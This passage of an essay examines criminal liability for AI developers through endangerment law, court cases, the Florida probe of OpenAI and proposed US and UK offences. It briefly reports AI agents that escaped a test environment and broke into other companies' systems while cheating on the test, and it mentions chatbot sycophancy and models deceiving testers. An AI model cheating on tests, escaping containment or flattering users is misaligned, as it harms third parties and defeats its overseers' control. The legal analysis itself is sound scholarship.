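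Multiplying the probability of harm by the number of deaths also gives strange results when the possible harm is extinction. With about eight billion people alive, a one in a million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. A prosecutor could then argue that almost any research with a tiny chance of causing extinction poses a substantial risk. But if courts ignored the number of people at risk, a company could endanger a whole city as long as the probability of disaster was low enough. A sensible court would probably count the scale of a disaster but demand solid evidence that it could happen.

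Ordinary chatbot errors pose a tiny risk in any one conversation, but a company can still expect about 100 deaths if one answer in ten million is lethal and its chatbot gives a billion answers. Prosecutors would argue that the relevant conduct is releasing the chatbot, which makes it almost certain that somebody will die. Selling cars also makes deaths almost certain, but car makers are not treated as criminals for it, mostly because society accepts the risk.

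### What makes a risk justifiable?

A developer would argue that AI is worth the risk because it helps doctors, scientists and millions of ordinary users. This is a reasonable argument, because the Code takes the purpose of the conduct into account. The developer might add that a less careful competitor would build the same system anyway. That argument is weaker, since a street racer cannot excuse dangerous driving by saying that someone else would have raced instead. Still, a jury might be more sympathetic to a company that had slowed its rivals down or shown them how to be safer.

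Many judges would hesitate to let a jury decide whether the world should have advanced AI. OpenAI made a similar argument in a civil case in Hawaii, saying that regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president, according to the plaintiff's Scientific American article, *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*.

Prosecutors need not show that AI as a whole does more harm than good if they can show that a company left out a cheap filter it knew would save lives. The benefits of AI do not justify leaving out the filter, unless adding it would have deprived users of something important. A single careless release is therefore much easier to prosecute than the attempt to build very powerful AI, which worries Krueger most.

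### What the company knew

Executives at AI companies have been unusually open about the dangers of AI. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A prosecutor could offer the statement as evidence that the signatories were aware of the risk.

An executive's statement that AI might one day destroy humanity would be limited evidence because it concerns the technology in general. The executive could believe it and still think that this year's chatbot is harmless. The defence would also cite the statement, along with the company's safety budget, as evidence that the company took the risk seriously. To show conscious disregard, prosecutors would need evidence of what the company knew about a particular system and what it did next.

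*It's Time to Hold AI Companies Liable* (Meyer, 2026) proposes this kind of inquiry. Erie Meyer, a former chief technologist at the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, thinks companies benefit when the debate is about how novel AI is, and would rather ask what executives knew and when. Meyer compares AI companies to tobacco companies, whose executives knew that cigarettes were dangerous and hid it. Meyer says OpenAI knew before it widely released ChatGPT that its models were sycophantic, tending to flatter users and agree with them. Such knowledge would be closer to proof of recklessness than a statement about extinction, because it concerns a specific defect. Prosecutors would still have to show that managers realised the sycophancy could get people killed.

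Using recklessness as the test for liability gives AI developers a reason not to look for dangers, because a company can be convicted on the basis of what it knew. A developer that tests thoroughly will accumulate far more documents describing what its system might do wrong than a rival that tests very little. This is a serious objection to the test, since most of what anyone knows about the dangers of AI models comes from people who deliberately looked for them.

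One reply is that gross negligence does not require awareness of the risk, so a company that did not test would have no defence if any reasonable developer would have tested. Gross negligence appears as criminal negligence in the New York State Senate's *Culpability; definitions of culpable mental states* (2014). But New York's general endangerment offences require recklessness, so a prosecutor who could prove only negligence would usually need a death to bring charges, and the charge would then be criminally negligent homicide. The reply therefore works only if legislators create a new offence of negligent endangerment.

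Existing law gives some protection against deliberate ignorance. A manager who cancels a test for fear of what it will find already suspects a danger, and a jury may treat that suspicion as awareness. Recklessness is harder to prove against a company that never thought of the test. Ramakrishnan (2026), writing in the Yale Journal on Regulation, would prefer that government bodies or neutral experts ensure in advance that developers properly investigate the risks of their models. If testing is compulsory, a company can no longer protect itself by choosing not to learn the risks.

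### Known dangers and unknown triggers

A developer may know that its system is dangerous without knowing how it will go wrong. The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, dealt with a similar problem in *People v. Warner-Lambert Co.* (1980).

Warner-Lambert made Freshen-Up chewing gum in a factory in Long Island City. Workers used a powder, magnesium stearate, to stop the gum from sticking to the machines, and its dust filled the air. In February 1976 the company's insurer warned that there was enough dust to explode and recommended an exhaust system. Managers decided instead to modify the machines to run without the powder, but by November they had modified only one. On 21 November the dust exploded, killing six workers and injuring dozens.

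A grand jury indicted the company and four of its managers and staff for manslaughter and criminally negligent homicide. Nobody could establish what had set off the explosion. One theory was a spark from a breaking machine. Another was that the liquid nitrogen used to cool the machines had condensed oxygen out of the air, which then ignited. Prosecutors argued that the trigger did not matter, and that the company would have been guilty even if lightning had struck the dust. The court disagreed and dismissed the indictment. It accepted that the defendants knew of a "broad, undifferentiated risk" of explosion, but held that they were not criminally liable for the deaths unless they foresaw, or should have foreseen, what triggered the explosion.

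This would be a valuable precedent for an AI developer facing a homicide charge. Suppose a company knew that users could sometimes get round its chatbot's safeguards, and someone died after a user did so with a new technique. The company would argue that it knew the safeguards could fail but could not have foreseen that technique, which it would compare to the spark that ignited the dust.

The precedent should matter less in an endangerment case, where prosecutors do not have to prove what caused a death. A 2007 fire at the former Deutsche Bank building in Manhattan illustrates the difference. The John Galt Corporation was demolishing the building when a discarded cigarette started the fire. Two firefighters died. Firefighters could not get water quickly enough because workers had removed a section of the supply pipe. Shapiro, Scheck and Bode (2011), in *Third Contractor Acquitted in Deadly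 Deutsche Bank Fire*, reported that the judge acquitted the company of the most serious charges and convicted it only of misdemeanour reckless endangerment.

The Appellate Division, First Department, upheld the conviction in *People v John Galt Corp* (2014). It pointed to a foreman who had ordered the removal of 42 feet of pipe despite knowing that firefighters would need it. The court did not ask whether the foreman could have foreseen the cigarette. The company was fined $5,000.

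Defence lawyers could still cite Warner-Lambert, where the court said the evidence did not support "any lesser included offense" either, though it did not discuss endangerment. They could also argue that the danger in both cases was well understood, since people know that a spark can ignite explosive dust and that firefighters need water. A general fear that AI might do something terrible is much vaguer.

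### The Uber crash in Tempe

The 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, is the nearest thing to a test of these laws on an AI developer. On the night of 18 March, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The car's software had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier but could not classify her as a cyclist, a pedestrian or something else, or determine that she was moving into its path. Uber had switched off the car's automatic emergency braking and relied on a backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to intervene. According to Newsday (2023), investigators said Vasquez was looking down while streaming a television show on her phone.

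The local prosecutor had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, so the case went to Sheila Polk, the attorney for neighbouring Yavapai County. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) said that Uber was not criminally liable but gave no reasons. Just Security treats the decision as an example of how hard it is to prosecute a developer without clear foreseeability or disregard of a known risk. That may be right, but it is a guess about her reasoning.

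There was evidence to support prosecuting Uber. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Vasquez's inattention was the main cause of the crash, but that Uber's inadequate safety procedures and poor oversight of its drivers contributed. Gizmodo reported that Uber executives had ignored detailed warnings from the company's safety team. In *The Reckless Tolerance of Unsafe Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2024), Helen Stamp argues that Uber was culpable for negligent homicide and notes that Arizona's legislators and courts have consistently supported criminal sanctions for companies.

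With Uber out of the case, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors therefore used endangerment law to reach a compromise after a death rather than to prevent one.

Critics say this kind of law scapegoats whoever is nearest to the machine. Vasquez's lawyer told the court that Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, and that it was "not a question of if but when" someone would be hurt. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* questions whether anyone in her position could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. Visual Expert criticises the Safety Board for blaming her after finding so many failings at Uber, including its lack of measures against the complacency people develop when supervising a machine that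 usually works.

The criticism is persuasive about Uber, but it does not make Vasquez innocent. Her lawyers said she had been reading work messages while the show played on another phone. Even so, she was not watching the road, which was her job. Her lapse was easier to prove because it lasted a few seconds and a camera recorded it, whereas Uber's mistakes involved many people over many months. At an AI company, the equivalent person might be a contractor who missed an alert or an engineer who approved a release under pressure from above.

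In the Deutsche Bank case, by contrast, all three men on trial were acquitted and only the company was convicted. Hughes Hubbard, a law firm that represented one of the men, says the defence called them scapegoats. For misdemeanours, New York holds a company responsible for any employee's reckless act if it was part of the job and on the company's behalf. If an engineer at an AI developer knowingly switched off a safeguard to meet a deadline, the company could be guilty on the same basis, even if prosecutors never charged the engineer.

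## New offences proposed for AI companies

The demolition company in the Deutsche Bank case was guilty because a foreman had acted recklessly. When an AI system causes the damage, there may be no employee who acted recklessly. Most of the offences that lawmakers and scholars have proposed for AI companies are meant to address this problem. Prosecutors in Florida are trying to solve it with existing law first.

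### The Florida State University investigation

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. Phoenix Ikner is charged with murder. A year later Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI after prosecutors read Ikner's conversations with ChatGPT. Ikner had asked about firearms, ammunition, when the campus was busy and where crowds gathered, according to Uthmeier's office (The Capitolist, *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes*, 2026).

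Florida's criminal investigation into OpenAI rests on the state's law of aiding and abetting, under which anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," Attorney General James Uthmeier said in his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026).

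Florida also has an endangerment offence, which punishes exposing someone to injury through culpable negligence. But it is a misdemeanour with a maximum sentence of 60 days in jail, whereas someone who aids a murder faces the penalty for murder. Aiding and abetting also suits the evidence that Uthmeier started with, which was one man's conversations with ChatGPT before a crime. An endangerment case would depend on how OpenAI had designed and tested ChatGPT for all its users.

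The theory's weakness is that it requires intention. Under Florida's standard jury instructions, the helper must have consciously intended the crime to happen, though the help itself can be slight. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes similar English law, under which a husband could become an accomplice just by replying "oh goody" when a killer tells him of a plan to murder his wife. Krook also discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot on the Replika app that he planned to assassinate the Queen. It replied, "That's very wise." A person who wrote that might have been an accessory, but the chatbot had no intention in law and no employee had written the reply.

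Uthmeier would therefore need to find somebody at OpenAI who wanted the shooting to happen, which is very unlikely, or persuade a court to treat ChatGPT's replies as the company's own crime. His office has subpoenaed OpenAI's policies on threats by users and on reporting crimes to the police, as well as staff lists and organisation charts. Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026) reports that he will decide on corporate liability after seeing what the subpoenas produce. The documents might help to prove recklessness or gross negligence by showing that managers tolerated a danger, but they are much less likely to show that anyone intended a murder.

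OpenAI denies responsibility. Its spokeswoman, Kate Waters, said that ChatGPT had given factual answers available across the internet and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity" (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI*). She added that the company had volunteered information to the police. The availability of the answers is not a complete defence. Someone who gives a killer a map to help him find his victim is an accomplice, even if every petrol station sells the same map. But the availability of the answers does support OpenAI's case on intention, because ChatGPT answers ordinary questions for everyone.

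No charges against OpenAI had been reported by late September 2026. Uthmeier had filed a civil suit against the company in June, and *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) reported a new filing in that case.

### Florida's proposed law

On 8 September 2026 Uthmeier proposed a law that would make companies criminally liable when their chatbots take part in crimes. It would apply to businesses that own, control or distribute an AI system, including those with "practical control" over its design, training, deployment or safety settings. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* lists the penalties as fines, payments to victims, court-ordered monitoring and suspension of the company's activities in Florida. Suspension could be far more serious than a fine for a large developer.

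Uthmeier's office did not say what knowledge or intent prosecutors would have to prove. If the law required intent, it would add little to existing law on aiding and abetting. If it required no mental state, a company could be guilty whenever its chatbot helped a criminal, however good its safeguards were.

It is also unclear when a chatbot "participates" in a crime. Uthmeier's office cites the case of a man accused of killing two University of South Florida doctoral students. He allegedly asked ChatGPT about disposing of a body and whether neighbours could hear a gunshot. A crime novelist might ask the same questions. Uthmeier says AI "picks the hour, chooses the place, and walks someone through the plan". That description would fit a chatbot that helped to organise an attack, but not one that answered a few isolated questions.

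The office did not release a full text with the announcement, and there have been no reports of one since. Florida's legislature will not consider a bill before March 2027 unless the governor or legislative leaders call a special session.

### The GUARD Act

Senator Josh Hawley introduced the GUARD Act (S. 3062) in the US Senate in October 2025 to protect children from harmful chatbots. Most of the bill concerns age checks and a ban on AI companions for minors, but it would also create two federal crimes that use recklessness as their test. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026 (Senator Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). There are no reports of a vote by the full Senate.

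The wording changed considerably between the introduced text, reproduced in AGORA's *S3062 GUARD Act 2025* (2025), and the committee version, the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026).

| | Introduced text | Committee version |
|---|---|---|
| What the defendant does | Designs, develops or makes available a chatbot | Makes a chatbot publicly available |
| Sexual offence | The chatbot "poses a risk of" soliciting, encouraging or inducing minors to engage in sexually explicit conduct | The chatbot engages minors in sexually explicit conduct, or erotically describes, simulates or shows it to them |
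| Violence offence | The chatbot encourages, promotes or coerces suicide, self-injury or imminent violence | The chatbot solicits, induces or coerces minors to commit suicide, self-injury, imminent violence or homicide |
| Fault | Knowledge or reckless disregard | Knowledge or reckless disregard |
| Maximum fine per offence | $100,000 | $250,000 |

Both versions apply to individuals as well as companies, but neither allows imprisonment. Even the higher fine would have little effect on a large developer unless courts counted many separate offences.

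Suppose testers pose as 14-year-olds and find that one conversation in 5,000 turns sexual, but managers proceed without changing the chatbot. Under the introduced text, prosecutors could have argued that the company was guilty even before release, because it was developing a chatbot it knew posed a risk. Under the committee version, they must wait for the release and then prove that the chatbot "engages minors" in sexual conduct. Because the testers were adults, it is unclear whether their transcripts would be enough, and prosecutors might need a conversation with a real child.

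The change removes much of the bill's value as an endangerment law, because prosecutors could no longer act before a chatbot reaches any children. The committee version still does not require injury, so a company could be guilty if its chatbot urges a child to commit suicide, even if the child ignores it. But it may not cover a developer that supplies a model to another firm if only that firm offers the chatbot to the public.

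Reason Foundation's *The GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights* objects that the bill as introduced punishes design choices that create "the possibility of harm, not the harm itself". The foundation, a libertarian think tank, argues that developers cannot fully predict what their systems will say, and that a vague criminal standard would lead them to restrict too much speech or leave the market. It also criticises the bill for having no safe harbour for companies that test their systems, document the results and fix the problems they find.

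Punishing the possibility of harm is not unusual; drink-driving laws do it too. The complaint about vagueness is stronger. The introduced text refers to "a risk" without setting a minimum, and almost any chatbot poses some risk of giving a child a sexual reply. A court might read "reckless disregard" as requiring a substantial and unjustifiable risk, but a developer could not be sure of that. Senators could have added "substantial and unjustifiable" to the bill and kept the offence based on risk. Neither version includes a safe harbour, although reckless disregard would be hard to prove against a company that had tested carefully and fixed the problems.

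### Failure to prevent harm

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on the test. They also broke into at least one other company's systems. Hugging Face worked with OpenAI to repair the damage and did not sue. No human had committed a crime that a court could attribute to OpenAI.

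Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, proposes an offence for this situation. Darryl Slabe is a former lawyer who led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences as a policy adviser in Australia. Under Slabe's offence, the prosecution would have to prove that:

- an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by statute, whether or not anyone knew or intended that it would; and
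- the defendant had developed and deployed the system, which includes using it internally.

The company would then be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the system from causing such harm, or from materially assisting or encouraging it.

Slabe models the proposed offence on section 199 of the UK's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. Under that section, a large organisation is guilty if an employee or other associated person commits fraud intending to benefit it, unless it proves on the balance of probabilities that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Section 199 therefore requires a person to have committed a crime. Slabe's offence would remove that requirement, so prosecutors would not have to show that an AI system's behaviour met the definition of a crime.

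This makes the offence broad. Much of the harm people cause is not criminal. A surgeon may injure a patient during a properly conducted operation, and a trader may ruin a competitor by making better decisions. If an AI system caused the same harm, its developer could be put on trial, and the court would have to rely almost entirely on the defence to separate crimes from accidents.

A harm threshold of death or very large financial losses would exclude the Hugging Face intrusion, which prompted the proposal, because the damage was contained. A lower threshold would cover the intrusion but also many minor failures. Slabe sets out the proposal in an article rather than a bill, and does not suggest a figure for the threshold or a scale of fines. The proposal would apply to companies rather than managers, and courts could order a company to withdraw a model or rebuild its compliance programme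 under supervision.

Slabe puts the burden of proof on the company because the company has the evidence. A recklessness test gives developers an incentive not to look for dangers. Shifting the burden would remove much of that incentive, because a company that had avoided testing would struggle to prove that it had taken reasonable precautions.

The main objection is that a jury would have to convict even if it thought the company was just as likely to have been careful as careless. Slabe acknowledges that the offence is effectively negligence with the burden of proof reversed. It might still be constitutional in the United States, because in Patterson v. New York (1977) the Supreme Court let a state require a murder defendant to prove a partial defence. But Slabe's offence would require much less fault than his closest American example, the crime of wilfully failing to maintain an adequate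 anti-money-laundering programme. TD Bank pleaded guilty over such a failure in 2024.

### Treating the AI system as an employee

Law professor Mihailis Diamantis would instead change the attribution rule. Under his proposal, as Slabe describes it, an AI system's conduct would count as the company's if the company controls the system and benefits from what it does, so the law would in effect treat the system like an employee.

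Applying existing crimes would spare legislators from having to define a new kind of harm. Uthmeier's remark about charging ChatGPT with murder makes more sense on this view, because a court could ask what crime the chatbot had committed and then hold OpenAI responsible. But the court would still need to find a guilty state of mind, which Diamantis would infer from a pattern of harmful conduct. Slabe thinks such a pattern could be difficult to prove, and a single disastrous conversation might not show one.

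Slabe also objects that the company's precautions would be irrelevant to its guilt, because the AI system's crime would simply count as the company's. The Hugging Face intrusion raises another difficulty, because the agents were cheating on a test that OpenAI was running for its own purposes and so were arguably working against its interests. Prosecutors could reply that OpenAI benefits from testing its agents, even when a test goes wrong.

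### Strict liability

Krook favours strict liability offences for developers whose systems cause public harm or systemic risks. These offences are attractive because they would be simpler to apply, since prosecutors would not have to prove what managers knew and juries would not have to decide how much testing was enough.

Slabe accepts strict liability for regulatory breaches such as missing a reporting deadline, and is sympathetic to it in civil claims. But Slabe argues that convicting a company of a serious crime when it could prove it had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is supposed to express. It could also discourage useful work. The US Supreme Court has largely confined strict criminal liability to public welfare and regulatory offences with modest penalties.

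This is persuasive if a careful company can prove that it was careful. If nobody knows what precautions are reasonable, the defence may offer very little protection, and Slabe's offence would work much like strict liability.

### Judging precautions without a settled standard

Juries can judge a company's safeguards. In 2018 a jury convicted Skansen Interiors, a small London refurbishment firm, of failing to prevent bribery, rejecting its defence that its simple controls were adequate for its size. But the government had published guidance on preventing bribery, as it later did for section 199, and most jurors understand what a bribe is.

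Some AI cases would be nearly as easy. In a case like the Hugging Face intrusion, experts could examine whether the company had properly isolated the test, whether anyone was monitoring the agents and how quickly staff could stop them. These are mostly questions of computer security, which has established practices. Experts would find it much harder to say what a reasonable developer does to stop a model from learning to deceive its testers, because no method is known to work reliably.

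A company on trial could argue in its defence that its competitors had been no more careful. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three intrusions that it had missed, and Meta made a similar disclosure. The argument would be weaker for tests run since those disclosures, because every large developer now knows that agents can escape test environments.

In a corporate manslaughter case, uncertainty about what the company should have done helps the defence, because prosecutors must prove a gross breach. Slabe's offence reverses the burden of proof, so the same uncertainty would help the prosecution. A company might be convicted because its experts could not show that its precautions met a standard that did not yet exist. Alternatively, jurors might be swayed by extensive written policies that had little effect on what engineers did. Legislators could reduce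 both risks by requiring a regulator to publish guidance before the offence took effect and to keep it up to date.

### The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

A British bill would have ministers write the precautions into law. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, drafted the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September 2026. The bill defines a superintelligent system as one that can seriously damage national security because it can overcome or evade the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police.

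The draft would make it a crime to develop such a system intentionally or with reckless disregard for the risk of doing so. The offence could be committed without any harm occurring or the system existing. Reckless disregard would include failing to consider the risk properly when a reasonable person would have, so it overlaps with negligence. Failing to follow the official precautions would normally be enough to prove reckless disregard if the failure was materially connected with the risk. Individuals could face life imprisonment, and companies could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. Courts would also have to confiscate the models involved.

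Because a speculative danger is hard to prove, the draft presumes a substantial risk whenever a company's work materially improves a model's ability to do certain things, including carrying out cyberattacks and manipulating people. This presumption may be too broad. Better programming ability often makes a model better at hacking, so the presumption could apply to much ordinary AI research. Supporters would say the breadth is intentional, because developers do not know which improvement will be dangerous.

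The bill is unlikely to pass. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government does not consider it the "right approach", and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that private members' bills very rarely become law. The bill would not cover work done entirely abroad, so the draft requires ministers to seek an international ban. A similar American bill, backed by Senator Bernie Sanders, proposes prison sentences of up to 20 years, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026).

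### The House of Lords amendment on chatbots

A narrower British proposal got further. In March 2026 the House of Lords approved amendments by Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, that would have made it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain harmful content. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) explains that the harmful content for adult users was content promoting terrorism, violence or threats to national security or public safety. For children it also included pornography and encouragement of suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The maximum sentence would have been five years.

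Companies would also have had to assess and address the risks before releasing a chatbot. An offence of supplying a chatbot without a proper risk assessment could apply before anyone was hurt, and it is much easier to prove that an assessment is missing than that a model is dangerous. But a company might produce a document that satisfies the law without making the chatbot safer.

In April the government replaced the offences with a power for ministers to amend the Online Safety Act and a duty to publish a progress report by December 2026. A minister told the Lords that the dispute was about the most "effective and enforceable" method, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). A supporter of the offences replied that the report would protect nobody in the meantime. The Crime and Policing Act became law on 29 April, and chatbots are due to come under the Online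 Safety Act's rules on illegal content.

### The Automated Vehicles Act 2024

Parliament has already created offences for companies that develop self-driving vehicles. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company must take responsibility for how an authorised vehicle drives itself. The company commits an offence if it gives the authorities false or misleading information relevant to safety, or withholds such information when required to provide it. It has a defence if it took reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. Senior managers who go along with the offence can also be guilty. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or 14 years for an aggravated offence involving death or serious injury. The government plans to implement the full scheme in the second half of 2027.

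These offences are easier to apply than most of the others because a court can compare what the company told the authorities with its records. They do not punish a company for being dangerous if it is honest about the danger. If Uber had told a regulator that it had switched off its test car's automatic emergency braking, it would not have committed this kind of offence, but the regulator could then have kept the car off the road.

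Before extending the same approach to chatbots and other general-purpose AI systems, Parliament would have to decide what their developers must disclose, and to whom. Britain does not require these developers to obtain authorisation before release.
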